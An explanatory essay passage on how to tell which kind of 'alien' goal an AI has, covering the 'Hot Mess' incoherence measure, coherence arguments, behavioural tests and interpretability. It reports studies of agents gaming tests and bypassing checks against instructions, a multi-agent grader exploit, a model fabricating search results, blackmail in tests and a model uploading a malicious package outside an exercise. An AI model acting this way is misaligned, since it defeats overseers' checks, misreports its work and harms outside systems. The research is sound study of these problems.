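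Averaging several answers reduces variance without changing bias. With o4-mini, variance was roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged. In the toy case, averaging four independent attempts would cut the random agent's variance from 1 to a quarter, but the agent that always lands 1 too high would still land 1 too high. The hospital assistant could similarly draft several replies and send the most common one, but it couldn't take back a reply a patient had already read. Hägele and colleagues note that many real-world actions are also irreversible.

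Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about AIs that consistently pursue a badly chosen training objective, and think their results make this problem relatively more important.

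### Do inconsistent answers mean inconsistent goals?

The strongest published criticism is that the measure reveals little about goals. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is almost 1, yet it is hardly ever wrong. A very capable AI pursuing a harmful goal could have the same score. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question would score close to 0, even though it has no goal.

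RobertM also separates failures of ability from failures of motive. A model that picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time probably has a false belief about chemistry. Its bias isn't evidence that it has the wrong goal.

A stable goal can also produce varied answers. An assistant whose only goal was to keep patients calm might say "no news yet" one evening and "the doctor will explain tomorrow" the next. These answers would count as variance in a measure based on wording, but both would leave the patient uninformed.

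In the discussion of RobertM's post, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment. In another reply, the team defended the basic idea, arguing that if a model's errors are mostly variance, an unintended goal is less likely to stay the same across copies of the model or over time. A deceptive AI with a fixed plan would show up as bias, because it would keep causing the same unwanted result.

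That defence works only if the plan could affect the test result. A deceptive hospital assistant might answer every science question as well as it could, since wrong answers would gain it nothing. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their need for tasks with well-defined right answers limits what they can measure about hidden or open-ended goals.

The questions about survival are the closest to being about goals. When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 one question about being disconnected, it switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. They chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the data. The switching suggests that the model had no settled answer, though it might still behave consistently if someone really tried to disconnect it.

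Other critics question why incoherence increases with reasoning. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more answers seem plausible than a short one. This effect would be a property of the questions, and comparing long and short answers to the same question would not rule it out.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes that a model may lose track of an instruction it read much earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and choose badly anyway. It also suggests how to tell these failures apart. On the ward, someone could repeat the instruction to be truthful just before the assistant replies. If the assistant then disclosed the result, it had probably lost track of the instruction. If it still concealed the result, researchers could give it a way to ask for more information.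 If it concealed the result even after both changes, that would be better evidence of a problem with its values. The post predicts that most failures come from losing track of instructions, but it doesn't run the tests.

Random failures can still do harm. *From drift to hot mess* accepts that the measure cannot support large claims about goals, but argues that variance matters in practice because it gets worse over long chains of actions.

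### Newer models

Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025, and much more capable models have since replaced the ones they tested. Later studies use different measures, so they do not show directly whether error-incoherence has risen or fallen. Some find a lot of repetition in newer models' errors.

In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to follow paths in pictures and report a sequence of eight colours. Each model saw the same pictures three times. When two of a model's attempts at a picture both failed, the wrong sequences were identical in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. Chance alone would rarely produce such matches because so many sequences are possible.

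*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, asked each question with two different sets of documents. It calculated how much an error on one version raised the probability of an error on the other:

risk ratio = P(second wrong, if first wrong) / P(second wrong, if first right).

The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 10.7 for a Gemini model. The paper concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors came from false beliefs rather than random variation. But differences in difficulty between questions can also produce a high ratio. A model that always answered five out of six questions correctly and tossed a coin on the sixth would have a ratio of 11, even though all its errors were random.

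Other tests measure consistency directly. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) uses questions that people find easy to measure whether a model answers correctly every time, on repeated tries and on close variants of each question. Models from several companies fail at least some of the questions. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* found no consistent relationship between a model's capability and the stability of its results, which agrees with the mixed findings on model size.

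These tests measure perception, knowledge and care, so they don't show whether the models' goals are stable. Experiments that give a model a reason to break a rule reveal more about this.

### Cheating in company

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether AI agents learn to cheat from one another. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Its instructions told it not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to write "ABORT" and explain why if it could not complete the task. An agent could therefore pass all the tests only by disobeying its instructions.

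Most of the experiments used a model called gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds, with a shared file that showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The file labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. Of the agents who could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who could see only honest work.

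With these agents, the measure from *The Hot Mess of AI* can make a strong effect of context look like randomness. If cheating counts as an error of 1 and following the rule as 0, and p is the share of agents that cheat, then the error is p, bias² is p², variance is p − p², and error-incoherence is 1 − p. Error-incoherence is 0.96 for agents that saw only honest work and 0.06 for those that saw an accepted cheat. If the two groups were the same size, measuring each separately and then combining them would give about 0.10, while pooling them would give 0.51. This calculation ignores differences between the programming problems.

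Cheating also began without an example to copy. In the first round, when the shared file was empty, 33% of team members cheated. Their instructions included a sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and Vaid traced the cheating to that sentence. When single agents received it, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and did not receive the sentence.

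The label on a cheat also affected how often agents copied it. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat marked as accepted in the file, but only 68% did so when the file also included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and some wrote in their reasoning that past records made the approach seem acceptable. But permission cannot be the whole explanation, because 59 of 172 agents who had seen a cheat still cheated when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat. The example also gives agents a method that works, which they may not have thought of themselves.

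The agents' later behavior is the best evidence that the motive depends on context. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty file in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had also come with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Most of the effect disappeared with the conversation, although the network had not changed.

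Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each network. Without warnings from honest agents, cheating spread to 30% of agents on the first problem. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheating has also spread among agents without a planted example. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. After they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through their shared library in 27 minutes, and the group used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved. Some agents were reluctant at first but joined in because of competition.

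These agents might still have one stable goal. A person who carries an umbrella only on wet days wants to stay dry every day. Similarly, an agent that always wanted its work accepted might cheat only once it knew how to cheat and knew that the cheating would be accepted. This explains the effect of the extra sentence, but it fits less well with the agents that copied cheats marked as rejected in the file. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to vary what an agent believes while keeping the social setting the same.

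The effect also varies between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Context-bound cheating is therefore not inevitable in language models, though Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Motives that belong to a character

A language model can write as a doctor, a villain or a helpful assistant, and the motives it displays may belong to the character it is playing. Carlsmith lists shifts between recognisable personas as one explanation for the misbehaviour researchers had seen by late 2025. On this account, each persona might have a fairly steady goal even though the model as a whole has none.

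*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) examines how narrow training can bring out a bad persona. The original model gave no misaligned answers in its test. After training on computer code with security holes, between about 2% and 5% of its answers were misaligned, depending on the run. The paper links the change to patterns of activity that represented a persona before the training. If that is right, the training did not need to build a new motive, because it could make an existing character appear more often. The rates are low, and the uncertainty ranges for several of them extend to zero.

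A separate result also suggests that different bad behaviours can be linked. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured how eight kinds of misaligned behaviour changed when researchers trained models further. A single factor accounted for 77.5% of the variation, and all eight tended to rise and fall together. If the eight had been unrelated, each factor would have accounted for about an eighth, or 12.5%. Deception was a partial exception, because it dominated a second factor that accounted for another 9.8%.

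Eight separate drives would probably not change together so closely. A single persona could produce this pattern, but so could a general weakening of the model's safety training. The result is also about changes caused by training, so it cannot show whether one trained model switches motives between conversations.

### Would a mixture of drives last?

An AI with many drives might not keep them all. According to coherence arguments, a powerful agent should end up behaving as if it were maximising one consistent utility function, because an agent with inconsistent preferences will accept avoidable losses.

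The standard example is a money pump. Suppose an AI prefers staples to pins, paperclips to staples, and pins to paperclips, and will pay a penny for each trade it prefers. Starting with a box of pins, it pays a penny to exchange them for staples, another to exchange the staples for paperclips, and a third to exchange the paperclips for pins. It has its pins back but is three pennies poorer, and a trader could repeat the cycle until the AI had no money left. Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky as a strong proponent of the view that powerful AIs would avoid such losses, and would therefore be coherent.

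Carlsmith is very sceptical that these arguments can predict how a real system will behave. He doubts that the theorems behind them, on their own, imply anything about the form its behaviour must take. He also distinguishes inconsistent preferences at one time from different preferences at different times. The AI that trades pins for staples has cyclic preferences at a single moment. An agent can avoid such cycles and still pursue something different tomorrow, and time does not appear in the theorems.

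His main example is an agent that refuses to lie. It may refuse to lie now even if this will lead it to tell five lies later. It isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number it will tell over its lifetime, and an observer who assumed it was would predict its behaviour badly. At each moment, its choices could fit a consistent utility function that gives great weight to not lying at that moment, but a different function would describe it later.

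The assistant that discloses results only to patients who ask aloud is similar. Suppose that hiding or releasing a result takes a minute of staff time. A patient who alternated between texts and phone calls could make the assistant waste staff time indefinitely. This looks like a money pump to the hospital, but the assistant gets what it prefers each time if it really prefers concealment in text conversations and disclosure in spoken ones. The hospital's loss therefore doesn't show that the assistant has a reason of its own to change its habits.

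Carlsmith adds that even a real loss may be too small to matter. People who want to succeed usually gain more from energy or charisma than from making their preferences immune to money pumps. Similarly, training might put little pressure on an AI to remove an inconsistency that rarely causes it a loss.

Research on models' preferences fits his distinction between one time and many times. Capable models seldom have cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, but how much of one thing they would trade for another still changes from task to task.

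Carlsmith takes a more practical version of the concern seriously. An AI that tries hard to make money but refuses to break the law will sometimes earn less as a result. The stronger its drive to make money, the more pressure there is to break the rule. A mixture of drives might therefore be unstable if one aims at distant outcomes and the others get in its way. That drive would give the AI a reason to weaken the others, while a habit that affects only what the AI does now gives it no reason to plan for the habit's survival.

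### From many drives to one simple goal

The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes another way a mixture could collapse. He offers it as his version of Yudkowsky's argument for misaligned inner goals, without claiming to endorse it.

According to one argument, an AI that began with many complicated drives could end up with one very simple goal. The first premise is that more intelligent minds represent the world in a more compressed way. Newton, for example, replaced separate rules for falling apples and orbiting planets with one law of gravity. An AI also has to represent its goals, so if all its representations become simpler as it grows more intelligent, its goals should too. The last premise is that the simplest goals resemble maximising squiggles.

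An AI hospital assistant might start with drives to soothe anxious patients, relieve pain, keep the ward quiet and help people sleep. It could notice that success at any of these usually lowers a patient's pulse, so "keep pulses low" would summarise all four. If the assistant adopted that summary as its goal, this foreign goal would replace its original mix of familiar concerns.

Ngo's argument is weakest where it moves from beliefs to goals. A simpler theory of gravity is better if it predicts the planets' motions as well as the old rules did, and observations can show whether it does. No observation can check a simpler goal in the same way. By the assistant's original drives, a low pulse in a patient who is still in pain is a failure, so an assistant that cared about pain would have a reason to reject the summary. One critic objected that simplifying a representation is not more intelligent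 if it makes the representation worse at its job. An AI with plenty of memory could keep the complicated version. Ngo acknowledged that the link between intelligence and compression might not hold for extremely intelligent AIs.

The argument is more plausible for an AI whose drives conflict. If it has to choose between them many times a day, it needs a way to settle the conflicts, and a simple rule may be attractive even if it fits some of the drives badly. People who try to turn their moral intuitions into a system face a similar choice. Some accept a simple principle along with conclusions they once found repugnant, while others keep their intuitions and put up with the conflicts.

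Yudkowsky's own view is less definite than the argument suggests. When Ngo asked how likely a misaligned superintelligence was to value mainly tiny squiggles, he guessed about one in four and said he had never considered the question before. He thought the guess was unlikely to be wrong by more than one or two orders of magnitude. His case depends more on the goal being worthless even to people with very broad values, which would be equally true if the AI valued giant mechanical clocks.

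He also said he would not be shocked if an AI's goals were far more complicated than human ones. Training might create new preferences much faster than evolution did, and many of them might survive when the AI reflected on what it wanted. Or the AI might start reflecting while its drives still contained a lot of random detail, and then make that detail permanent. An AI that had behaved incoherently could then acquire a stable goal that depended partly on when it happened to start reflecting.

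## How could one tell which kind of alien goal an AI has?

The woman whose hospital assistant told her there was no news of her biopsy could not work out the assistant's goal from that one reply. The hospital's staff can learn more by giving the assistant the same case again, changing parts of it and comparing the replies. Suppose they are considering five explanations for the reply.

The assistant's goal may be to keep records tidy. A woman who learns that she has cancer will call back, ask for a second opinion and move her appointments, which clutters her chart. Hardly anyone wants a tidy chart for its own sake, so this goal has foreign content.

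The AI's concept of patient welfare may be close to the right one but wrong in some cases. For example, it might consider a patient well if she feels well when the conversation ends. That is correct for most patients, but the AI would wrongly consider a woman with a tumour she cannot feel to be well until news of the tumour upset her.

The AI may value honesty, but much less than comfort. In that case, it sees the lie as bad but tells it anyway to spare her the shock.

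It may have a context-bound drive, and conceal bad news from patients who write but not from patients who ask aloud.

Or its behaviour may be incoherent, so that only chance decides whether it conceals the result.

### Four tests on the ward

Test (a) repeats the identical case, say twenty times. An assistant that conceals by chance will sometimes tell the woman the truth, while the others will nearly always give the same reply. An assistant that values comfort only slightly more than honesty may also vary its replies, so the staff should choose a case that is not a close call. Error-incoherence is one way to score the results.

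Test (b) changes the setting but keeps the facts. The woman might ask aloud instead of by text, or at night instead of in the morning. Only the assistant with a context-bound drive should change its reply. But if spoken conversations leave no entry in the chart, an assistant whose goal is tidy records will also start telling the truth when she asks aloud, so the staff have to log spoken and texted conversations the same way.

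Test (c) varies the stakes on each side. The tumour might need only watching, or it might kill her within months unless she starts treatment. She might be very anxious, or she might be a retired surgeon who takes bad news calmly. Let C be the distress the news would cause, let H be the harm of deceiving her, and let w_C and w_H be the weights the assistant gives them. If it values honesty but values comfort more, it conceals the result when

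w_C × C > w_H × H.

If w_C is fifty times w_H, the assistant will tell her the truth once the harm of deceiving her is more than fifty times the distress. An assistant that assumes she is well whenever she feels well will respond to her distress but not to a danger she cannot feel. An assistant that wants tidy records will respond to neither the distress nor the danger.

A tipping point is alien only if it is far from where people would put it. Carlsmith thinks developers should give even an AI's rule against lying a finite weight, and therefore a tipping point, because an AI with an absolute rule might become obsessed with the tiniest risk of breaking it.

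Test (d) uses cases where the human concept and a rival concept would lead to different actions. Suppose a man with high blood pressure feels perfectly well but has run out of his tablets, which have no side effects. Renewing the prescription requires no lie and upsets nobody. An assistant that values comfort more than honesty will renew it, but one that equates being well with feeling well has no reason to. To test for an interest in tidy records, a nurse can offer to handle the woman's case without adding anything to her chart.

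| Explanation | (a) Identical case repeated | (b) New setting, same facts | (c) Stakes varied | (d) Concepts come apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants tidy records | Conceals every time | Conceals | Neither danger nor distress matters | Tells the woman if nothing goes in her chart |
| Near-miss concept of welfare | Conceals every time | Conceals | Distress matters, but unfelt danger does not | Lets the man's tablets lapse |
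| Values honesty, but comfort far more | Conceals every time | Conceals | Both matter, and there is a tipping point | Renews the tablets but conceals the biopsy result |
| Conceals only in some settings | Same reply every time | Reply changes | Depends on the setting | Depends on the setting |
| Conceals by chance | Replies vary | Same mix of replies | No reliable pattern | No reliable pattern |
| Pairs the test separates | Chance from each of the others | Setting from each of the others | Records, concept and weighting from one another | Records, concept and weighting from one another |

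Tests (c) and (d) separate the same pairs, but (c) can fail if the assistant gives honesty no weight. It would then conceal the result however much the woman lost by not knowing, just as an assistant that did not recognise the danger would. The blood pressure case still works, because an assistant with no regard for honesty may still care about the man's health.

### Tests on real models

Researchers have begun to run similar tests on language models. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email from a company in Myanmar seeking investment. A legal review in the company's files revealed that its main client used its product for mass surveillance. The model added a warning to the email 65% of the time. When the researchers replaced the review with something mundane, the model never added a warning.

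The model may have objected to the surveillance, but the recipient of the disclosure also mattered. Removing the ethically troubling content lowered the disclosure rate to 35%, a larger drop than any other single change produced. With the same content, the model disclosed the problem 88% of the time to the company's board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. Singh and colleagues argue that a model with purely ethical motives would have disclosed it more evenly, and that the recipient's financial stake seems to matter.

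A new recipient changes both the setting and the stakes, so this experiment combines tests (b) and (c). The model may care about people who could lose money, or it may have learned that people tell boards things they don't tell landlords. Singh and colleagues consider changes of this kind their most effective method, but warn that it can be hard to know what a change has altered.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a case closer to test (c). Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a software library that already contained many of the errors the check looks for. These errors blocked its work until it fixed them, and 13% of the time it bypassed the check, against its instructions. If the model was avoiding effort, it should do this less often when there were fewer errors, and the rate did fall smoothly as the researchers reduced their number. If it had misunderstood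 the task, it should sometimes have said that the errors should stay, but it never said this when asked about the case in the third person.

The researchers also tested whether the model tried to hide its cheating. When it could choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, it did not choose a narrower review after cheating. But it might have behaved well because it suspected a test, and the same problem affects all four tests on the ward. Nobody knows the model's true motive, so *Model Incrimination*, the paper behind this work, looks for agreement between independent experiments.

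Asking the AI about its goal is quicker but less reliable. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had no planted goal, falsely confessed on four of 22 questions about hidden goals and related matters. Ethics was not the reason Kimi K2.5 cited most often for its warnings, even though removing the ethical content had the largest effect.

### One goal, two descriptions

The line between a near-miss concept and a strange weighting is less firm than the table suggests, because it depends on the words people use. Suppose honesty means both saying nothing false and leaving no false impression, and another hospital's assistant follows only the first part. It truthfully tells a woman with cancer that most biopsies like hers come back clear, and she goes home reassured.

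Suppose an assistant avoids saying anything false but doesn't care whether it leaves a false impression. People who had only the word "honesty" would say that the assistant has a near-miss concept of it. In most conversations, replies that say nothing false also leave no false impression, so the assistant's concept and the human one usually apply to the same replies. People who called saying nothing false "truthfulness" and leaving no false impression "candour" could instead say that the assistant has a strange weighting, because it values truthfulness as they do but gives candour a weight of zero.

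Let T be 1 if a reply says nothing false and 0 otherwise, and let F be 1 if it leaves no false impression and 0 otherwise. The assistant's goal is

T = (1 × T) + (0 × F).

The left side describes a goal with one unusual concept, and the right side describes a goal with two ordinary concepts and an unusual weight. The two sides are equal for every reply, so no behavioural test can distinguish them. Looking inside the network might make one description more natural. For example, if the network represented false impressions separately but those representations had no effect on which reply it gave, a weight of zero would be a good description.

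The assistant that equates being well with feeling well can also be described, in finer terms, as giving no weight to illness that patients cannot feel. No test could distinguish between these descriptions, because they describe the same assistant. The blood pressure case does distinguish this assistant from one that gives no weight to honesty.

The difference between a strange weighting and a near-miss concept is sometimes substantive. An assistant that would sometimes upset a patient a little to correct a serious false impression gives candour some weight, and calling its concept of honesty a near miss would hide that. Some ways of dividing a concept are also contrived. Schmonesty would count as a strange weighting if people valued "honesty about mild news" and "honesty about grave news" separately, but they don't. It is sensible to speak of weights when people already recognise the parts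 as separate values, and of a near-miss concept when somebody has to invent the parts to describe the AI.

### Can behaviour alone reveal a goal?

All four tests rely on behaviour, and there is a mathematical limit to what can be inferred from it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows what an agent would do in every situation and wants to infer its goal. They were writing about machines that infer what humans want, but their argument also applies to inferring what an AI wants.

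They describe an agent by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. A fully rational planner would earn as much reward as possible, while other planners may be biased or forgetful. If π is the agent's behaviour, then any pair that satisfies

p(R) = π

is a possible explanation of it. For any reward function whatever, some planner satisfies the equation. One that always does is a planner that ignores the reward function and simply produces π. The behaviour therefore rules out no goal at all.

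Suppose the hospital assistant discloses mild results and conceals grave ones. It might value doing this and act accordingly, it might value the reverse and always do what it values least, or it might value nothing and follow a fixed rule. All three explanations predict the same reply in every situation, so more tests would not distinguish them. The CoinRun researchers could learn about their agents' goals by moving the coin because they assumed that the agents were competently pursuing some goal.

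Choosing the simplest explanation of an AI's behaviour may not identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They show that reversing both, which leaves the behaviour unchanged, makes the program hardly any longer. The explanation that an agent wants something is therefore about as simple as the explanation that it wants the opposite and always fails to get it. The odd explanations above need little more than a description of the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that a realistic account of a human's goals and biases would be more complex than these. Simplicity also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language that expresses any chosen explanation in a single character.

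The observer therefore needs some assumptions that cannot come from observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People constantly make them about one another, and often agree about who is being irrational. The tests on the ward depend on the assumptions that the assistant understands the chart and usually does what serves its goal.

The staff would hardly suspect an assistant of always doing what it values least, but it could realistically be making a systematic mistake. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases where a model's worrying behaviour had a benign explanation. In one, testers planted defamatory claims about Anthropic in the search results given to its model Claude Opus 4.5, and the model made up other results. This looked like deception, but the model had apparently taken the planted text for an attempt to manipulate it, and its training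 had taught it to ignore such attempts.

The same post defines motives as simple, easily described factors that help explain a model's behaviour in many contexts. This is a reasonable normative assumption, but it would exclude an AI's goal if that goal rested on a concept too complicated for people to describe.

### Looking inside

Developers can also examine the network that produces the behaviour. This may show what the AI believes, and so help them tell a bad goal from a mistake.

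In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. In one, Claude Mythos 5 was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation.

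The model may have believed this, or it may have suspected the truth and given real harm little weight compared with completing its task. Anthropic investigated by replaying the incident from just before the model committed to its plan, with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the internet might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise about as often as before. It abandoned its original way of uploading the package only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet.

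The researchers also used natural language autoencoders, in which one adapted copy of a model turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into an English description and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. Mythos 5 referred to a simulation during 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the environment was real, although the model expressed no doubt about the simulation in its written reasoning at that point. A second tool found slightly more internal signs of words such as "perhaps" when the model called its surroundings simulated than in comparable passages.

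If these doubts were real, the incident would look more like strange weighting than an honest mistake. Anthropic considers the internal evidence inconclusive, partly because the autoencoder's output can be fabricated.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an accurate reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the model's activity, not that it correctly explains what the activity does. For example, an autoencoder might report that a model believes it is being tested when the model has only detected that the prompt looks artificial.

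Šekrst and Geld prefer tests where researchers change something inside the network and check whether the behaviour changes as their explanation predicts. In one test, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, its answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

Unless researchers test whether changing an internal pattern changes a model's behaviour, they may mistake a pattern that predicts the behaviour for one that causes it. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found a pattern that accounted for about 80% of the variation in a behaviour related to judging risk, but had no causal effect on it. The hospital's developers could look for a pattern that represents the patient's distress, weaken it, and see whether the assistant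 begins to disclose grave results. If the assistant did, it probably wasn't withholding them to keep records tidy. But it might either place a strong weight on comfort or have a concept of welfare that depends on how patients feel, and this test wouldn't show which.

### Researchers find what they can read

Carlsmith's warning about selection effects applies here, because researchers may be more likely to find the representations that people can understand. The effect could be large. Suppose that 100 representations influence a model's behaviour, and people could understand only 20 of them. If researchers found 80% of those 20 but only 5% of the other 80, they would report 16 that people could understand and 4 that they could not. Understandable representations would make up 80% of the findings, compared with 20% of the full set.

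Some methods can make an alien goal harder to recognise because they favour descriptions that people can easily understand. An autoencoder that describes a model's internal representations in text could reconstruct them accurately without writing readable English. Šekrst and Geld explain that its descriptions are readable because developers first train it on English summaries, then penalise it for straying from that style. It will therefore produce a fluent description even for a representation that has no good English description. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) uses a language model to identify what another model is learning to pursue, and instructs it to propose objectives that a typical person can understand.

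Research that starts with human concepts has a similar limitation. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) examines internal representations of emotions. According to the news site The Decoder, the researchers located each emotion using 1,000 generated stories about it. Strengthening the pattern for "desperate" made the model resort to blackmail more often in a test, and strengthening "calm" made it do so less often. This is good evidence that the model has human-like concepts that affect what it does, but a method that begins with a list of human emotions is unlikely to find an emotion that humans lack.

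Tests with planted goals do not show whether a method would work on a goal that no one could put into words. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) trained models to promote a fictional dessert, defend an obsolete theory of planetary motion, or praise the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six paired runs, its method ranked the feature for the planted goal first. These goals are peculiar, but people can easily name them.

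Researchers can partly avoid this by choosing patterns by their effects before trying to name them, as the AlphaZero researchers did. Test (d) also has a selection effect, because staff can only build a case that separates two concepts if they have thought of the rival concept. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that deliberately trying to provoke odd behaviour would reveal alien motives, provided the AI was not faking good behaviour.

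### Alien in more than one way

An AI's goal can also be alien in two ways at once. Suppose an assistant has a near-miss concept of calm, counting a patient as calm when she stops asking questions, and a strange weighting, valuing this kind of calm far more than honesty. Test (c) might reveal the tipping point between honesty and apparent comfort, and the developers might then train the assistant to give honesty more weight. It would now tell the patient that she has cancer, but it might use such technical language that she gives up asking about it. To discover the near-miss concept, the developers would need a different case, such as a patient who is silent because she is terrified. A nurse would sit with her, but the assistant would count her as calm.

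One motive can also hide the effect of another. When Singh and colleagues moved the company in their email from Myanmar to Sweden, Kimi K2.5 warned investors about as often as before, so anyone who changed only one thing at a time would have concluded that the country was irrelevant. But once the researchers had removed several other reasons for a warning, the same change noticeably reduced how often the model warned investors. Removing the relevant reasons together reduced the rate to about 3%.

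*Propensity Inference* (2026) varies several features of a situation, including whether the AI's values conflict with human values and whether people will review its actions. The number of versions needed to test every combination grows quickly as features are added. If a case has four features that can each be present or absent, changing them one at a time takes five versions, including the original, while testing every combination takes sixteen.

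## Which kinds did alignment writers mean by "alien"?

The writers who made "alien" a common word for AI used it for several kinds of misaligned goal but seldom set these out as alternatives. Someone has to think of comparing two explanations before a test can separate them. An author's claim can also differ from what the wording suggests, and both can differ from what the argument needs.

### Possible minds and possible goals

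Yudkowsky's early work covered whole minds as well as their goals. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which is about how to design the goals of a benevolent AI, also analyzes how AI and human psychology are likely to differ. Psychology includes what a mind wants and how it learns, remembers and reasons.

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky described a map of all possible minds. Humans occupy a tiny dot on it, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ very much. Larger regions around the dot contain the minds people might one day become, and the rest of the map contains everything else. He suggested that two AIs from that outer region might have less in common than a person has with a petunia.

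He supported this by counting possible minds. A trillion bits can specify 2 to the power of a trillion different minds, and each one is a possible exception to a claim that all minds have some trait or that none do. It would therefore be rash to insist that every intelligent machine must care about its own survival, or that none could love paperclips.

All four kinds of alien goal presumably exist somewhere on this map, but we can't infer from the number of possibilities which kinds training would produce.

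Bostrom applies the same picture of a space of minds to goals. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky about old science-fiction magazine covers that show a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently assumed that the insect would find her attractive, as a man might. They treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, when it depends on the mind of the observer.

Bostrom calls goals such as counting grains of sand "bizarre by our lights". Their content is foreign, but they are otherwise quite ordinary, since a child could understand them. He mostly argues that such goals are possible, but he comes closer to a prediction when he says that an AI with a simple goal of this kind would be easier to create than one with human-like values.

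He instead applies the word "alien" to an AI's makeup, which he suggests could be "so alien" that nothing in it clearly corresponded to beliefs or desires. He doesn't infer that such an AI would have a strange goal, because its builders might still be able to make it pursue any goal they liked.

Bostrom's warning applies equally to an AI whose goal has foreign content and to one that gives familiar values strange weights. He argues that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as staying in operation. The warning assumes that the goal lasts. Bostrom reasons that an agent will protect its goal from changes so that its future self keeps working towards it. An AI whose aims varied by chance from one run to the next would have no lasting goal to protect. His 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, makes much the same argument.

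### The different claims in "AGI Ruin"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *AGI Ruin* is a numbered list of reasons to expect that a very powerful AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote it in June 2022.

Point 33, where he calls AI "utterly alien", belongs to a group of points about whether people could make an AI safe by reading its thoughts. He writes that nobody knows what GPT-3, an early language model, is thinking. He expects its thoughts would not translate well into human ones even if people could see past the numbers in its network. This is a claim about non-human concepts. He doesn't mention what the AI wants, and doesn't need to, because people who can't understand an AI's thoughts can't check them for dangerous plans, whether it wants squiggles or healthy patients.

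The points about goals come earlier in the list. In point 16, Yudkowsky argues that training an AI very hard on an exact target does not make it pursue that target in new situations. Evolution, for example, selected humans for passing on their genes, but people don't explicitly aim for that. In point 21, he explains why wrong goals survive training when wrong beliefs do not. A false belief leads to bad predictions, so training corrects it, but a wrong goal that happens to fit the training cases causes no mistakes there to correct.

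These points leave open which kind of wrong goal an AI would have. Point 20 is more specific. People who rate an AI's answers make systematic errors, so an AI that learns perfectly from their ratings will learn the errors too. Suppose that the rating of a reply is

rating = value + error,

and that raters on the hospital ward tend to overrate soothing replies. An honest reply with a value of 8 and no error gets a rating of 8, while a soothing lie with a value of 3 and an error of 6 gets a 9. An assistant that maximised the rating would choose the lie. Random errors would cancel out over many ratings, but this one always favours the same sort of reply.

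The assistant's goal has foreign content if it is the rating itself, and is a near-miss concept if it is the assistant's own version of "good reply", with the raters' mistakes built in. Yudkowsky's argument works with either. Elsewhere in the list he uses simpler examples, such as the two imaginary AIs in point 35, one with the goal of making paperclips and the other staples.

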